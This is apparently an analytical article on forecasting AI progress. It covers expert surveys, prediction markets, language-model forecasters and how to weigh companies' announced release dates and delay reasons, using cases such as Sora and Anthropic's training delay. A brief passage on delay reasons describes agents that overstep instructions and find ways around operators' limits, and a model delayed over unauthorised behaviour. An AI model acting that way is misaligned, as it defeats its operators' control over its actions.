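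Respondents did worse on events outside the benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based on old data for OpenAI, and the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Respondents expected revenue to reach 3.4 times the starting figure, which would have been about $22 billion if they had been given the correct one. The old data therefore explains roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, as revenue reached 4.8 times its starting level in a year.

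By contrast, respondents overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological or similar weapons from "medium" to "high", and it did. Another question, on the risk of AI persuasion, was never resolved because OpenAI removed the category.

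AI Digest found most of the 421 respondents through its newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a representative sample of any group. Nearly three-quarters reported some experience in AI, and four in five of those had five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030. The conference researchers, surveyed at about the same time with the same definition, gave 2042. That 12-year gap is a good reason to check who answered before citing either date.

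The survey's organisers wanted to track the view behind *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI takes over AI research and capabilities then surge. The benchmark results barely test that view. People who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast higher scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone could also expect rapid gains on benchmarks but slow effects on the world. Ege Erdil, one of the two researchers who revised Laplace's rule, has argued for AI timelines of several decades, while Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, expected AGI around 2031. They disagree partly about how much benchmarks measure progress towards AGI.

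The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Epoch AI quotes, thinks models are becoming impressive as fast as optimists predict but useful only at the slower rate sceptics predict. The revenue figures are evidence against his claim about usefulness. Fast-moving measures can also surprise well-informed people. In January 2026 Planned Obsolescence forecast METR's time horizon for the year, and by early March the forecast already seemed clearly too low.

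For the film, these records suggest adding a few points to a panel's forecast when the outcome depends on text models. They give little guidance on video quality, because forecasters in these tournaments weren't asked to predict what viewers would accept. The nearest case is Scott Alexander's image bet, where Metaculus forecasters were 90% confident but were wrong because the judge was strict.

### Crowds and markets

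Metaculus pools people's forecasts without using money and gives more weight to people who have been right before. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 settled yes-or-no questions on the site, 56 of them about AI. The crowd beat Laplace's rule both overall and on the AI questions, but its lead on those questions was about 70% as large. They may have been harder, or the site's best forecasters may know less about AI.

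Metaculus's most popular AI questions are about when a "general" system will arrive. The easier one, for "weakly general AI", requires a system that can pass the SAT (an American university entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play video games, pass a Turing test and explain its choices to the judges. In July 2026, Metaculus listed a forecast of August 2028 for this question and October 2032 for a harder one.

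The median forecast date for a capability threshold can move later even while models improve. Suppose forecasters see a 25% chance each year that a model will reach the threshold, which puts the median about 2.4 years away. If a year passes without that happening and they still see a 25% chance each year, the median is still about 2.4 years away, so the date has moved a year later. To keep the original date, they would have to raise the yearly chance to about 39%. Improvement at the pace they expected may not justify that increase.

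A single system also has to meet all the requirements. If it had a 90% chance of passing each of the five tests and the results were independent, it would have a 59% chance of passing all five. Somebody must also run the tests, and a company has little reason to enter its model in a Turing test if its customers want coding tools. The forecast date therefore depends partly on whether anyone will run them. The film question has the same weakness, because its blind test needs about 400 viewers. A forecaster who thinks there is a 25% chance that a capable system will exist, and an 80% chance that someone would then test it, should forecast 20%.

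Prediction markets combine opinions through bets, and larger bets move the price more. In a small market, a single trader can move it a long way. In many small markets, people trade against an automatic formula. The simplest version holds a pool of Yes and No shares and keeps the product of the two quantities constant. If the pool has 100 of each, the price is 50%, and a bet of 100 on Yes raises it to 80%. With 10,000 of each, the same bet raises the price only to 50.5%. The price in the box-office market with four traders therefore reflects little more than the opinion of whoever traded last.

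Errors in market prices last longer when the deadline is distant, because traders have less reason to correct them. If a market puts the film at 26% and a trader is sure the right figure is 20%, a No share costs 74 cents and is worth 80 cents on average. That is an expected gain of about 8% for tying up money until the deadline, and in a play-money market the trader earns no real money. So a gap of a few points between a forecaster and a market is not much of a disagreement.

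The film-making markets are also inconsistent with each other. AI Digest listed a 78% chance that AI would make a film from a script and a 67% chance that it would write a high-quality film script from a prompt, apparently by the same date. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 52%, twice Manifold's 26% for a whole film from a prompt. It would be higher if the same advances helped with both. Traders were probably applying different standards of quality in different markets, and trading was too thin to give anyone much reason to correct the inconsistency. Manifold's main market also counts private systems, so the probability for the stricter film question could be lower than 26%.

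Markets on when a company will release a model raise another problem, because some people already know the plan. Outside testers had GPT-4 months before the public did. An entrant in both the Hypermind contest and the institute's tournament commented on Steinhardt's 2023 post that they had known GPT-4's MMLU result many months early and had not forecast that question. One reader replied that they preferred the more accurate forecasts that insider trading produces. Another objected that testers and employees have a duty to keep the companies' information secret.

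Outsiders can't tell from a price which of these attitudes prevailed. A sudden rise in the chance of a release this month could come from an employee, someone who read a rumour, or one large bet in a market with little trading. A price that stays low is also weak evidence, since the people who know the date may be forbidden to trade. These markets are most useful when many people trade in them and the price moves before any public news.

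### Language models as forecasters

A forecaster can also ask a language model, which costs almost nothing to use and was trained on most of the literature. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The main tests used advances made after each model's training data ended. The models had to predict whether an advance would happen by a given date, choose the method that would achieve it, propose a method and predict the month it would happen.

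The best model, GPT-5.4, chose the right method from four options 79% of the time, against 25% for guessing. The six models' predictions of whether an advance would happen were right 45% to 53% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. On average, all six predicted that advances would come later than they did, GPT-5.4 by 9.5 months and the older GPT-4o by almost three years. Searching the web for material from before the cutoff helped only partly.

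The sample probably exaggerates the lateness, because the researchers could only include advances that had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so its forecasts could be years too late but only months too early. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would look late on such a sample. The yes-or-no results are harder to attribute to this effect, because the researchers mixed real advances with altered versions that had not happened. Models released since then, such as GPT-6 Astra, may do better.

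*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, estimates that good supporting software improves AI forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. In one series of contests between forecasting programs in autumn 2025, 86% of the winners combined several forecasts instead of relying on one. Programs that used more research services also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.42, although no single search service gave a significant advantage.

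Whether such programs now match the best human forecasters is still disputed. *Not So Fast*, by the superforecasting firm Good Judgment, calls for a new contest in which people and models would update their forecasts over time on questions from real decision-makers. The firm has an interest in the result because it sells human forecasts, though it also uses AI in its work and keeps people involved in every client forecast.

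For the film, a language model is likely to be more useful for listing ways a system could succeed than for estimating the chance that one will. The list might include generating each scene many times and using a second model to choose between the versions, or building the sets as three-dimensional scenes so that they stay the same between shots. The forecaster can then check whether anyone is working on these methods. A forecaster who also wants a probability should ask several models several times, take the median, and give it less weight than the forecast of a crowd of people with track records in forecasting.

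## Weighing an announced date

Companies know more about their own products than survey respondents and traders do, so an announced date should usually change a forecast. The size of the change depends on how often companies keep such dates and how readily they announce dates they will miss. Most research on announced dates predates generative AI and concerns computers, software and telephone equipment.

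### How often announced products arrive late

Marketing researchers call a formal statement about a product well before its launch a preannouncement. In *When Is a Preannounced New Product Likely to Be Delayed?* (2004), Wu, Balasubramanian and Mahajan surveyed senior managers in computer hardware, software and telecommunications, most of them heads of marketing. They wrote to 1,252 managers and received 201 replies, 113 of which described a recent preannouncement in enough detail to use. Eighty of those 113 products (71%) missed their announced date, by an average of 9.3 weeks. The delays ranged from one week to a year.

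The survey may understate long delays. Managers described their most recent preannouncement from the previous two years, so a three-year delay could not appear in the results. Only 16% of the managers replied, and those whose products had embarrassed the company had less reason to reply.

Long delays were more common in an older study, *Truth or Consequences* (Bayus, Jain and Rao, 2001), which examined 123 important software products that companies had announced in advance between 1985 and 1995. According to Wu and colleagues, 47% of them arrived more than three months late. The survey gives only an average slip, but if its delays followed an exponential distribution, with short slips common and long ones increasingly rare, about 18% of its products were more than three months late. The difference may come from the products, since a company's most important software is often its most ambitious,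 whereas the managers in the survey could report on anything they had announced.

Wu and colleagues also asked managers to rate statements about the product and the company on a seven-point scale, and estimated how the ratings related to the delay. Delays tended to be longer when the company had announced the product to answer or pre-empt a competitor, and when the product was more innovative. They tended to be shorter when departments worked well together and when senior managers insisted on punctuality. Coordination between departments had the strongest link, with each extra point associated with about 1.1 weeks less delay, while each extra point for innovativeness was associated with about 0.6 weeks more. There was weaker evidence that companies were more punctual when they dominated their market or had partners who could punish them for a delay.

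Products that replaced one the company already sold were later than others. The researchers had expected companies to hurry these products, because customers would stop buying the old one while they waited. They suggest that managers become more reluctant to give up a product that sells well as the date approaches.

The managers gave their ratings after they knew whether the product was late, so some may have blamed poor coordination in hindsight. Outsiders can more easily judge the competitive motive and the novelty of the product. Both are common in AI, which suggests that a date for a new frontier model deserves less trust than a date for a new version of an accounting program. Pressure from partners is a reason for more trust, since businesses that build their software on one company's model can often switch to another's.

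### Honest dates can still be too early

A company can miss its date without having misled anyone. The planning fallacy is the tendency to believe that one's own project will go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 psychology students who were close to finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. The students also predicted when they would submit if everything went as well as possible, and if everything went as badly as possible.

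| Prediction | Average predicted time | Share who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best estimate | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as badly as possible | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, a week longer than their worst-case predictions. That average leaves out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. The predictions were still informative, because students who predicted later dates tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 between predicted and actual times.

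An outsider can therefore keep the announced dates in the same order but allow more time for each. The students took about 1.6 times as long as their best estimate. At that ratio, a launch promised in ten months would come in about 16. Companies with experienced project managers may do better than students working alone. But the same researchers cite a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long power-station overhauls would take, and *Backward planning*, a later paper, reports the same bias in a wide range of personal, academic and work tasks.

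In another experiment in the 1994 paper, the bias disappeared when the researchers told people to connect their past experiences with their prediction. In a separate experiment, people who predicted how long someone else would take overestimated the time. A forecaster outside the company may also overestimate, and a record of the company's past promises is a safeguard against that.

Some companies announce dates in bad faith. Vaporware is a product that its maker announces but delivers very late or never. According to *Vaporware, Suddenware, and Trueware*, a theoretical analysis, a company may falsely announce a product to deter rivals from developing the same thing. Choi, Kristiansen and Nahm (2010), in *Vaporware*, treat such announcements as "cheap talk", or statements that cost nothing to make. In their model, the announcements can still carry some information about the product because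 the company has a reputation to protect.

### Fourteen AI announcements

The AI industry's own record is short but more relevant. The table starts with five prominent cases (GPT-5, OpenAI's open-weight model, Apple's Siri, Grok 5 and Sora) and adds nine well-known promises from the same period. In each case, the company or one of its leaders publicly gave a date or a rough timeframe. The list is not a random sample, and it leaves out products that nobody announced in advance.

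Vague promises have to be converted into deadlines. Here "weeks" and "shortly" mean within six weeks, "months" means within six months, and "early next year" means by the end of March. The slip is the time between the last date the promise allows and the date of delivery.

| Product | Promise | Delivery | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini Ultra | December 2023: "early next year" | 8 February 2024 | None |
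| OpenAI's Sora | March 2024: "later this year" | 9 December 2024 | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o voice mode | 13 May 2024: a test version "in the coming weeks" | 30 July 2024, for a small group | 5 weeks |
| Microsoft's Recall, a searchable record of a PC's screen | 20 May 2024: 18 June | 25 April 2025 | 10 months |
| Apple's more personal Siri | June 2024: over the next year | Not by the end of 2025 | More than 6 months |
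| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku | June 2024: "later this year" | 4 November 2024 | None |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus | June 2024: "later this year" | Never | No delivery |
| xAI's Grok 3 | July 2024: by the end of the year | 17 February 2025 | 7 weeks |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 20 December 2024: around the end of January | 31 January 2025 | None |
| OpenAI's o3 | 20 December 2024: "shortly after" o3-mini | 16 April 2025 | 5 weeks |
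| OpenAI's GPT-4.5 | 12 February 2025: "weeks" | 27 February 2025 | None |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 | 12 February 2025: "months" | 7 August 2025 | None, with 5 days to spare |
| OpenAI's open-weight model | 31 March 2025: "in the coming months" | 5 August 2025 | None |
| xAI's Grok 5 | August 2025: by the end of the year | Not by August 2026 | More than 7 months |

Companies kept seven of the 14 promises, or 50%, which is better than the 29% in the managers' survey. But the result depends on the conversion rule. If "months" means three months rather than six, GPT-5 was 12 weeks late and the open-weight model five weeks late, and companies kept only five of the 14 promises, or 36%. OpenAI seems to have meant less than six months for the open-weight model. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told users not to expect the model that month, and in July he postponed it again, a few days before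 the planned launch.

Of the seven products that slipped, the voice mode, o3 and Grok 3 arrived five to seven weeks late, close to the average for late products in the survey. Recall was ten months late, Siri and Grok 5 were more than six months late and still unreleased when the table's record of them ends, and Claude 3.5 Opus never came out. Anthropic's next Opus model was Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. An AI product in this list was likely to be very late once it was two months late.

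Companies kept promises with short deadlines no more often than those with longer ones. They kept two of the four promises due within about six weeks, and five of the other ten. Results differed more between companies. OpenAI kept five of its seven promises, and xAI kept neither of its two. By Laplace's rule, those records give OpenAI a 67% chance of keeping its next date and xAI a 25% chance. OpenAI's figure falls to 44% if "months" means three months.

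A company can also meet its announced date with a less capable product than it described. When OpenAI previewed Sora, Altman said it could make videos of up to 60 seconds, according to the Futurism article that also reported the promise of a release that year. The version released in December made clips of at most 20 seconds. Wu and colleagues point out that a company can often launch on time by accepting lower quality, so the forecaster should write down what the company promised to deliver and when. For the film question, a system that arrived on time but made 20-minute films would count as a miss.

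### Updating on an announcement

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance that a company will ship a product by the end of June, and the company then announces that it will ship "by June". The forecaster needs to estimate how likely the company would be to make this announcement if it were going to ship by then, and how likely it would be to do so if it were not. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio.

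The calculation is easiest with odds, which compare the probability that something happens with the probability that it doesn't. A probability of 25% is odds of 1 to 3. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

If the probability that the company would announce "by June" is 0.8 when it will ship by then and 0.4 when it won't, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.4 = 2. The announcement doubles the odds of shipping by June from 1:3 to 2:3, which raises the probability from 25% to 40%, so the company is still more likely than not to miss the date.

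| Company | Probability of announcing if it will ship on time | Probability of announcing if it won't | Likelihood ratio | A 25% forecast becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company in the example | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 40% |
| A company that rarely announces too early | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 73% |
| A company that always has a date to offer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 25% |

The second probability, the chance of announcing a date that the company will miss, matters most and is harder to estimate. Competition raises it. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which about a quarter of preannouncements responded to a competitor's announcement or launch. The planning fallacy also raises it, because staff who sincerely expect to finish in June will announce June whether or not they are right. A company that loses customers or pays penalties when it is late has a reason to avoid announcing dates it will miss.

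A company's silence is also evidence. The company in the example stays silent with probability 0.2 if it will ship by June and 0.6 if it won't, so the likelihood ratio is 1/3. Its silence lowers the odds that it will ship by June from 1:3 to 1:9, and the forecast from 25% to 10%. Silence from a company that never announces anything in advance would not change the forecast.

The table of 14 promises measures how often companies ship on time after announcing a date, so its 50% already accounts for the announcement. A forecaster who starts from that 50% and then doubles the odds because the company has announced a date counts the same evidence twice. The likelihood ratio is for forecasters who start from something else, such as a trend in the models or the usual gap between a company's releases. Forecasters can use each method to check the other. If the starting forecast was 25% and announced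 products arrive on time half the time, the odds rise from 1:3 to 1:1, which implies a likelihood ratio of 3.

Repeated announcements also add less evidence than they seem to. If the head of a company promises a date of June at a conference and the head of product repeats it in an interview a week later, both are probably relying on the same internal schedule. The second statement shows only that the schedule didn't change that week. Reporting from a supplier or a customer with its own information would be stronger evidence.

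### When the date passes

A forecaster can turn an announced date into a probability distribution over possible delays. They might start with 40% on the product arriving on time, 30% on a delay of up to three months, 20% on a delay of three months to a year, and 10% on a longer delay or no release. That makes a 30% chance of a delay longer than three months, between the 18% estimated from the managers' survey and the 47% that Bayus and colleagues found.

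If the date passes and the product hasn't arrived, the forecaster rules out the first possibility. The other three had a combined probability of 60%, so the forecaster divides each one's probability by 0.6.

| Arrival | Before the date | Date passed | Three more months passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 40% | – | – |
| Up to three months late | 30% | 50% | – |
| Three months to a year late | 20% | 33% | 67% |
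| Later or never | 10% | 17% | 33% |

If the date is missed, the probability of arrival in the following three months rises from 30% to 50%. The probability of a very long delay also rises, from 10% to 17%, and then to 33% if those three months pass without arrival. The ratios between the remaining possibilities stay the same because the forecaster has learned only that the product has not arrived yet. Any other news, such as a public demonstration or the departure of the project's leader, needs its own likelihood ratio.

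The slips in the table of AI products roughly match this split. Three of the seven were shorter than three months, compared with 50% in the example. The example may still give too little weight to the last group, since three of the seven products had not arrived by the end of the record.

Elon Musk, who heads xAI, had promised Grok 5 by the end of 2025, but that November he moved the date to the first quarter of 2026. Using the example's split, a forecaster would have given the model a 50% chance of arriving in that quarter once 2025 had ended without it. Musk's new date deserved little extra weight, because he had just missed the old one and the forecaster already considered that quarter the most likely. When the quarter ended without the model, the chance of a delay of more than a year, or of no model at all, would have risen to a third.

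With the same split, the chance of arrival depends heavily on the time between the promised date and the question's close. If a company promised a film-making system by the end of June 2028, the product could slip six months and still arrive before the film question closed at the end of that year. The chance of arrival by then would be 40% plus 30% plus about a third of the 20%, or about 77%. If the company promised the same system by the end of December, any slip would miss the close and the chance would be 40%. Both figures cover only the product's arrival, and its film would still have to pass the viewers' test.

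### Venue, precision and cost

Some announcements deserve a much higher likelihood ratio than others because a company would be less willing to make them if they were false. Its willingness depends on where it makes the statement, how precise the wording is, and the consequences of being wrong. Anthropic described the same decision in two places in autumn 2026, which allows a useful comparison.

On 26 October Anthropic filed the prospectus for its share sale with the American financial regulator. The filing has 335 pages, 93 of them about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In the pages on risks, Anthropic stated that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for a new model. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, quotes the passage. On 30 November, 11 days after the shares began trading, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario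 Amodei, described the delay in an essay on slowing AI development.

| | Prospectus, 26 October | Essay, 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the delay | "for more than a month" | At least six weeks |
| Dates | "recently" chosen, no start date | From November to January |
| Stated purpose | Protecting the model's weights from theft | Protecting the weights and improving alignment |
| Further delay | – | If safety progress falls short by January |
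| Main audience | Investors deciding whether to buy | The public and lawmakers |

The two accounts are compatible, since six weeks is more than a month. The prospectus is the stronger evidence that Anthropic changed its schedule. American law lets people who buy newly issued shares sue the company over an important false statement in the prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. A false claim in the essay could also have led to a lawsuit, because Anthropic was a listed company by then, but investors would have had to prove that it misled them knowingly or recklessly.

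Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 30% chance that Anthropic would postpone a training run that autumn. If the company would report a delay in its prospectus with probability 0.5 when there was one and 0.02 when there wasn't, a reported delay has a likelihood ratio of 25 and raises the forecast to 91%. In an essay that presents Anthropic as a careful company, the probability of reporting a delay that didn't happen might be 0.2. The likelihood ratio would then be 2.5, and the essay alone would raise the forecast only to 52%. These inputs are guesses, but the two results would still be far apart if the inputs changed a lot. The forecaster shouldn't multiply the two ratios, because both statements come from the same company and Amodei is unlikely to have contradicted the prospectus in his essay.

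Risk warnings in a prospectus deserve less trust. Companies list almost every risk they can think of, partly because omitting one can also lead to a lawsuit. Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports the filing's warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Anthropic would probably have included that warning whether or not it expected to slow down, so the warning's likelihood ratio is close to 1. The statement about pretraining describes something the company had already decided to do, and it could be false in a way that a warning about what "could" happen cannot.

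The essay is more useful on timing, though less precise than it first appears. With a minimum delay of six weeks, a move from November to January could mean a slip of anywhere from 42 to 91 days. If the delay is exactly six weeks, the original date must have been 20 November or later. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by January. January is therefore the earliest start, and a forecaster should put a good part of the probability on later months.

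It is harder to tell how much the delay hurt Anthropic. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that a draft of the prospectus called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases necessary to stay competitive. Yeni Safak reports that more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing as saying that the company would not pace the frontier on its own. A voluntary delay conflicts with both that position and the commercial pressure to release quickly, which makes Anthropic's claim of one more believable, since people rarely invent facts that damage their own case. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few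 months apart.

Tech Trenches disputes that the delay cost much. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, so customers saw no gap in the products. The shares also closed up 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to the Associated Press. An index provider was adding them to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the essay. Shares usually fall when a company announces a delay. Singhal and Hendricks (1997) studied 101 companies that admitted missing a promised launch date and found that their market value fell by 5.25% on average.

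The comparison isn't quite fair, because those companies had broken a public promise and Anthropic had not. Nobody outside the company had been waiting for a training run in November. For the same reason, the case doesn't belong in the table of 14 promises, and it is weak evidence of whether Anthropic keeps the dates it gives its customers.

Tech Trenches also objects that outsiders cannot check the original start date or the new one, because Anthropic is the only source for both. This criticism is fair for the January date but weaker against the claim that a delay took place. The blog itself concludes from the legal risk that Anthropic "moved" something. Outside evaluators with access to the company's records could in principle confirm the dates. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, but its published findings were about the speed of the company's progress.

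Statements about AI films have so far been much weaker on all three counts. Sundar Pichai's remark about high school film-makers appeared in a magazine article and named neither a product nor a date, and Google would lose nothing if it proved wrong. He would probably have said something similar whether or not such a system was close, so a likelihood ratio of 1.1 seems generous. That ratio would raise a 22% forecast to about 24%. A contract that obliged a developer to deliver a one-prompt film system to a studio by mid-2028, with a penalty for lateness, would justify a far larger increase.

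## Reading the reasons companies give for delay

The reason a company gives for postponing a product can matter more to a forecast than the new date. If a company holds back a video model because people might use it to fake election footage, the model must already be able to make such footage, and the company could release it now. If the company is instead delaying because faces change from shot to shot, it doesn't yet have the model it promised.

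| Reason for delay | Does the capability already exist? | What it suggests about the remaining time | Outside evidence that would confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Usually | Months, while the company builds safeguards | Testers or selected users who already have the model |
| Model oversteps its instructions | Yes, but not reliably | Unclear, since the fix may mean more training | Findings by outside evaluators |
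| Security | Depends on the work that has stopped | Days for a repair, longer if training hasn't begun | Evaluators with access to the company's systems |
| Computing power and cost | Yes, at a high price | Falls as prices fall | Prices, queues and usage limits |
| Poor quality | Not at the promised level | Longest and least certain | Independent tests and unedited samples |
| Copyright and law | Usually | Depends on courts and licences | Lawsuits and licensing deals |
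| Changed priorities | Often | No date, and perhaps never | Cancelled contracts and departing staff |

### What each reason implies

OpenAI's rules show why a delay over misuse usually implies a working model. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability in a dangerous field such as cyberattacks, and during development as well for one with "Critical" capability. If OpenAI postpones a release to finish the safeguards for a High model, it has already judged that the model has that capability. A slowdown during development is weaker evidence, because the company may be acting on a suspicion. The capability is also narrow, so a model that is too good at cyberattacks to release may be no better than its predecessor at planning a film.

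A model that oversteps its instructions can do the task but also does things nobody asked for. How long a fix will take is hard to judge because the fix may weaken the ability itself. An agent that keeps trying when something blocks it will finish more tasks but will also find more ways around its operators' limits. A film-making system could have this problem too, since it might call a video model thousands of times with nobody watching and would have to stay within the user's budget.

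The effect of a security delay on a forecast depends on which work has stopped. If a company stops running a finished model while it repairs the surrounding computer systems, the capability already exists and the delay may last days. If it postpones pretraining until it can protect the new model's weights from theft, that model does not exist yet.

A company that blames a delay on cost implies that its model works but is too expensive to offer widely. DoNews' *AI视频生成没有「终局」* (2026), a Chinese column on the video industry, puts the price of Seedance 2.0 Mini, a cheap model from ByteDance, at about 0.5 yuan per second of video. At that price, the footage for an 80-minute film would cost 2,400 yuan, or about $340. If the system discarded seven times as much footage as it kept, as the hobbyist's film project did, the cost would be about $2,700. That cost might stop a company from offering free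 films to millions of people, but not from selling them to a few hundred, and selling to a few hundred is enough for the film question. However, a cheap model's footage may not be good enough, and better models cost more.

Companies seldom admit that poor quality has delayed a model, so forecasters usually learn about it from the press. A specific fault with a known fix can take weeks to resolve, while a general shortfall in ability may never go away. In December 2023 The Information reported that Google had postponed launch events for its Gemini model because it handled some questions in languages other than English badly. Google announced the model days later and released the largest version in February. In May 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. Meta had still not released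 it at the end of that year.

Infrastructure problems can delay a model. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had delayed its R2 model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips, and had gone back to Nvidia's for training. xAI planned to train Grok 5 at a data centre that it was still building in 2025, so construction could have delayed the model even if the research was on schedule. Outsiders can check these explanations more easily than most, because chip orders, power connections and buildings leave records.

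Copyright disputes usually concern a model that already exists, because studios and artists need to see its output or learn about its training data before they can complain. A company can often still release the model with the disputed material blocked. The film question doesn't require famous characters, so such restrictions would hardly affect it.

A company often gives several reasons for a delay, and the release has to wait until every problem it names is resolved. If three independent problems each have a 70% chance of being resolved by June, the chance that all three will be is 34%. The least flattering reason deserves the most weight, because a company has little motive to invent it.

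### Sora, from preview to closure

OpenAI's video model Sora had almost every kind of delay within two years. The company previewed it in February 2024 without a release date. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is slow enough to grab a snack* reports, citing Bloomberg, that OpenAI was holding the model back because it wanted to avoid safety risks in a year with many elections and because the model wasn't technically ready. Bloomberg saw some evidence of the technical problems when it gave OpenAI four prompts. OpenAI returned only two videos, saying its researchers were short of time, and in one of them a parrot turned into a monkey.

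In March Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, gave cost as another reason for delay. *Mira Murati admits election misinformation is a concern* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that she told the Wall Street Journal Sora was "much, much more expensive" to run than the company's image generator. She also said OpenAI wouldn't release anything it lacked confidence in when it came to global elections, and that she wasn't sure whether it had trained Sora on YouTube videos. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is stuck in research limbo* reports that the head of YouTube warned of possible legal problems, and that OpenAI later attributed Sora's research status to "conversations with policymakers". Murati had nevertheless promised that Sora would "definitely" come out that year.

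OpenAI released Sora on 9 December 2024, 34 days after the American election. The date is weak evidence that elections caused the delay, because any date late in the year would also fit. OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), the safety document for the release, provides better evidence. Outside testers tried a version without the final safeguards in early 2024, and they examined more than 15,000 generations from September to December. Over nine months, more than 300 other users in over 60 countries made at least 500,000 requests. A working model therefore existed during the whole delay, and hundreds of outsiders could have contradicted OpenAI if one hadn't.

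Cost may also explain why the released model's clips were so much shorter than the advertised ones, since long clips need disproportionately more computing power. Outsiders cannot tell which obstacle took longest to remove. A forecaster who put the chance of a 2024 release at about 80% because of Murati's promise would have done well, but one who expected minute-long clips would have been wrong.

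While Sora was unreleased, several Chinese companies introduced video models, including Kling and MiniMax, and the American company Runway introduced two. The Decoder judged that Runway's models didn't yet match what OpenAI had demonstrated. People who wanted any good video generator had a much shorter wait than people who wanted Sora.

OpenAI released Sora 2 with a social app on 30 September 2025 and suggested that it might be "the GPT-3.5 moment for video". TheWrap's *RIP Sora* describes the copyright trouble that immediately followed. Users put famous characters into their clips, and studios objected to rules that made them opt out. OpenAI promised safeguards, but interest was already fading. In December Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reports, citing TechCrunch, that downloads had dropped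 45% by January.

On 24 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora. Axios reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora used a great deal of computing power. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026) cites the Wall Street Journal as reporting that OpenAI planned to concentrate on business and coding products before a possible share sale, and that Fidji Simo, who ran its applications, had warned about "side quests". *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (Jacobs, 2026) gives the most concrete detail, citing Reuters' sources as saying that Sora's growing needs had left other research teams with less computing power.

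Outsiders had almost no warning. OpenAI had published a post about Sora's safety the day before, and Disney's staff were discussing Sora's future with OpenAI half an hour before they learned of the closure. The companies' deal ended before any money changed hands. According to a notice on OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the product has been unavailable since 26 April 2026, so the public had a version of Sora for just over 16 months.

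Reported costs need checking as much as reported dates. A DoNews column cites estimates that Sora cost about $10 million a day to operate and more than $10 million a month in computing. The daily figure is equivalent to about $300 million a month, so the two estimates are unlikely to cover the same costs. The column also blames the model's unpredictable results, which made budgeting hard for professional customers. A system that makes a film from one prompt would have to be much more predictable.

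Sora may still return. On 12 October 2026 The Information, relying on one source, reported that OpenAI was discussing access to the model with a start-up founded by the film producer Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former Sora research lead Bill Peebles and the former Dropbox finance chief Sujay Jaswa. PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Video Model Sora Could Get a Second Act* (2026) notes that it was unclear whether the start-up would receive the model's weights. The reported talks don't confirm a revival, but they suggest that a capability can outlast the product, since OpenAI still had something to license half a year after the closure.

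The closure also affects how to settle the film question. A system that makes good films could come out in 2027 and close within a few months, before anyone has organised a blind test with 400 viewers. Judges should therefore be able to test a saved film after the system has closed, as long as they can show that it came from an eligible prompt.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's delays in 2026

In 2026 both companies gave mostly safety and security reasons for slowing down.

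| Company | What it delayed | Length | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Part of the training for models it meant to release | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Security, monitoring and alignment |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned training run of that kind | Still on hold on 18 August | The same |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Security |
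| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date given on 28 September | Unauthorised behaviour |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Protecting the weights and improving alignment |
| Anthropic | General release of some advanced models | No date given | They fell short of the company's standards |

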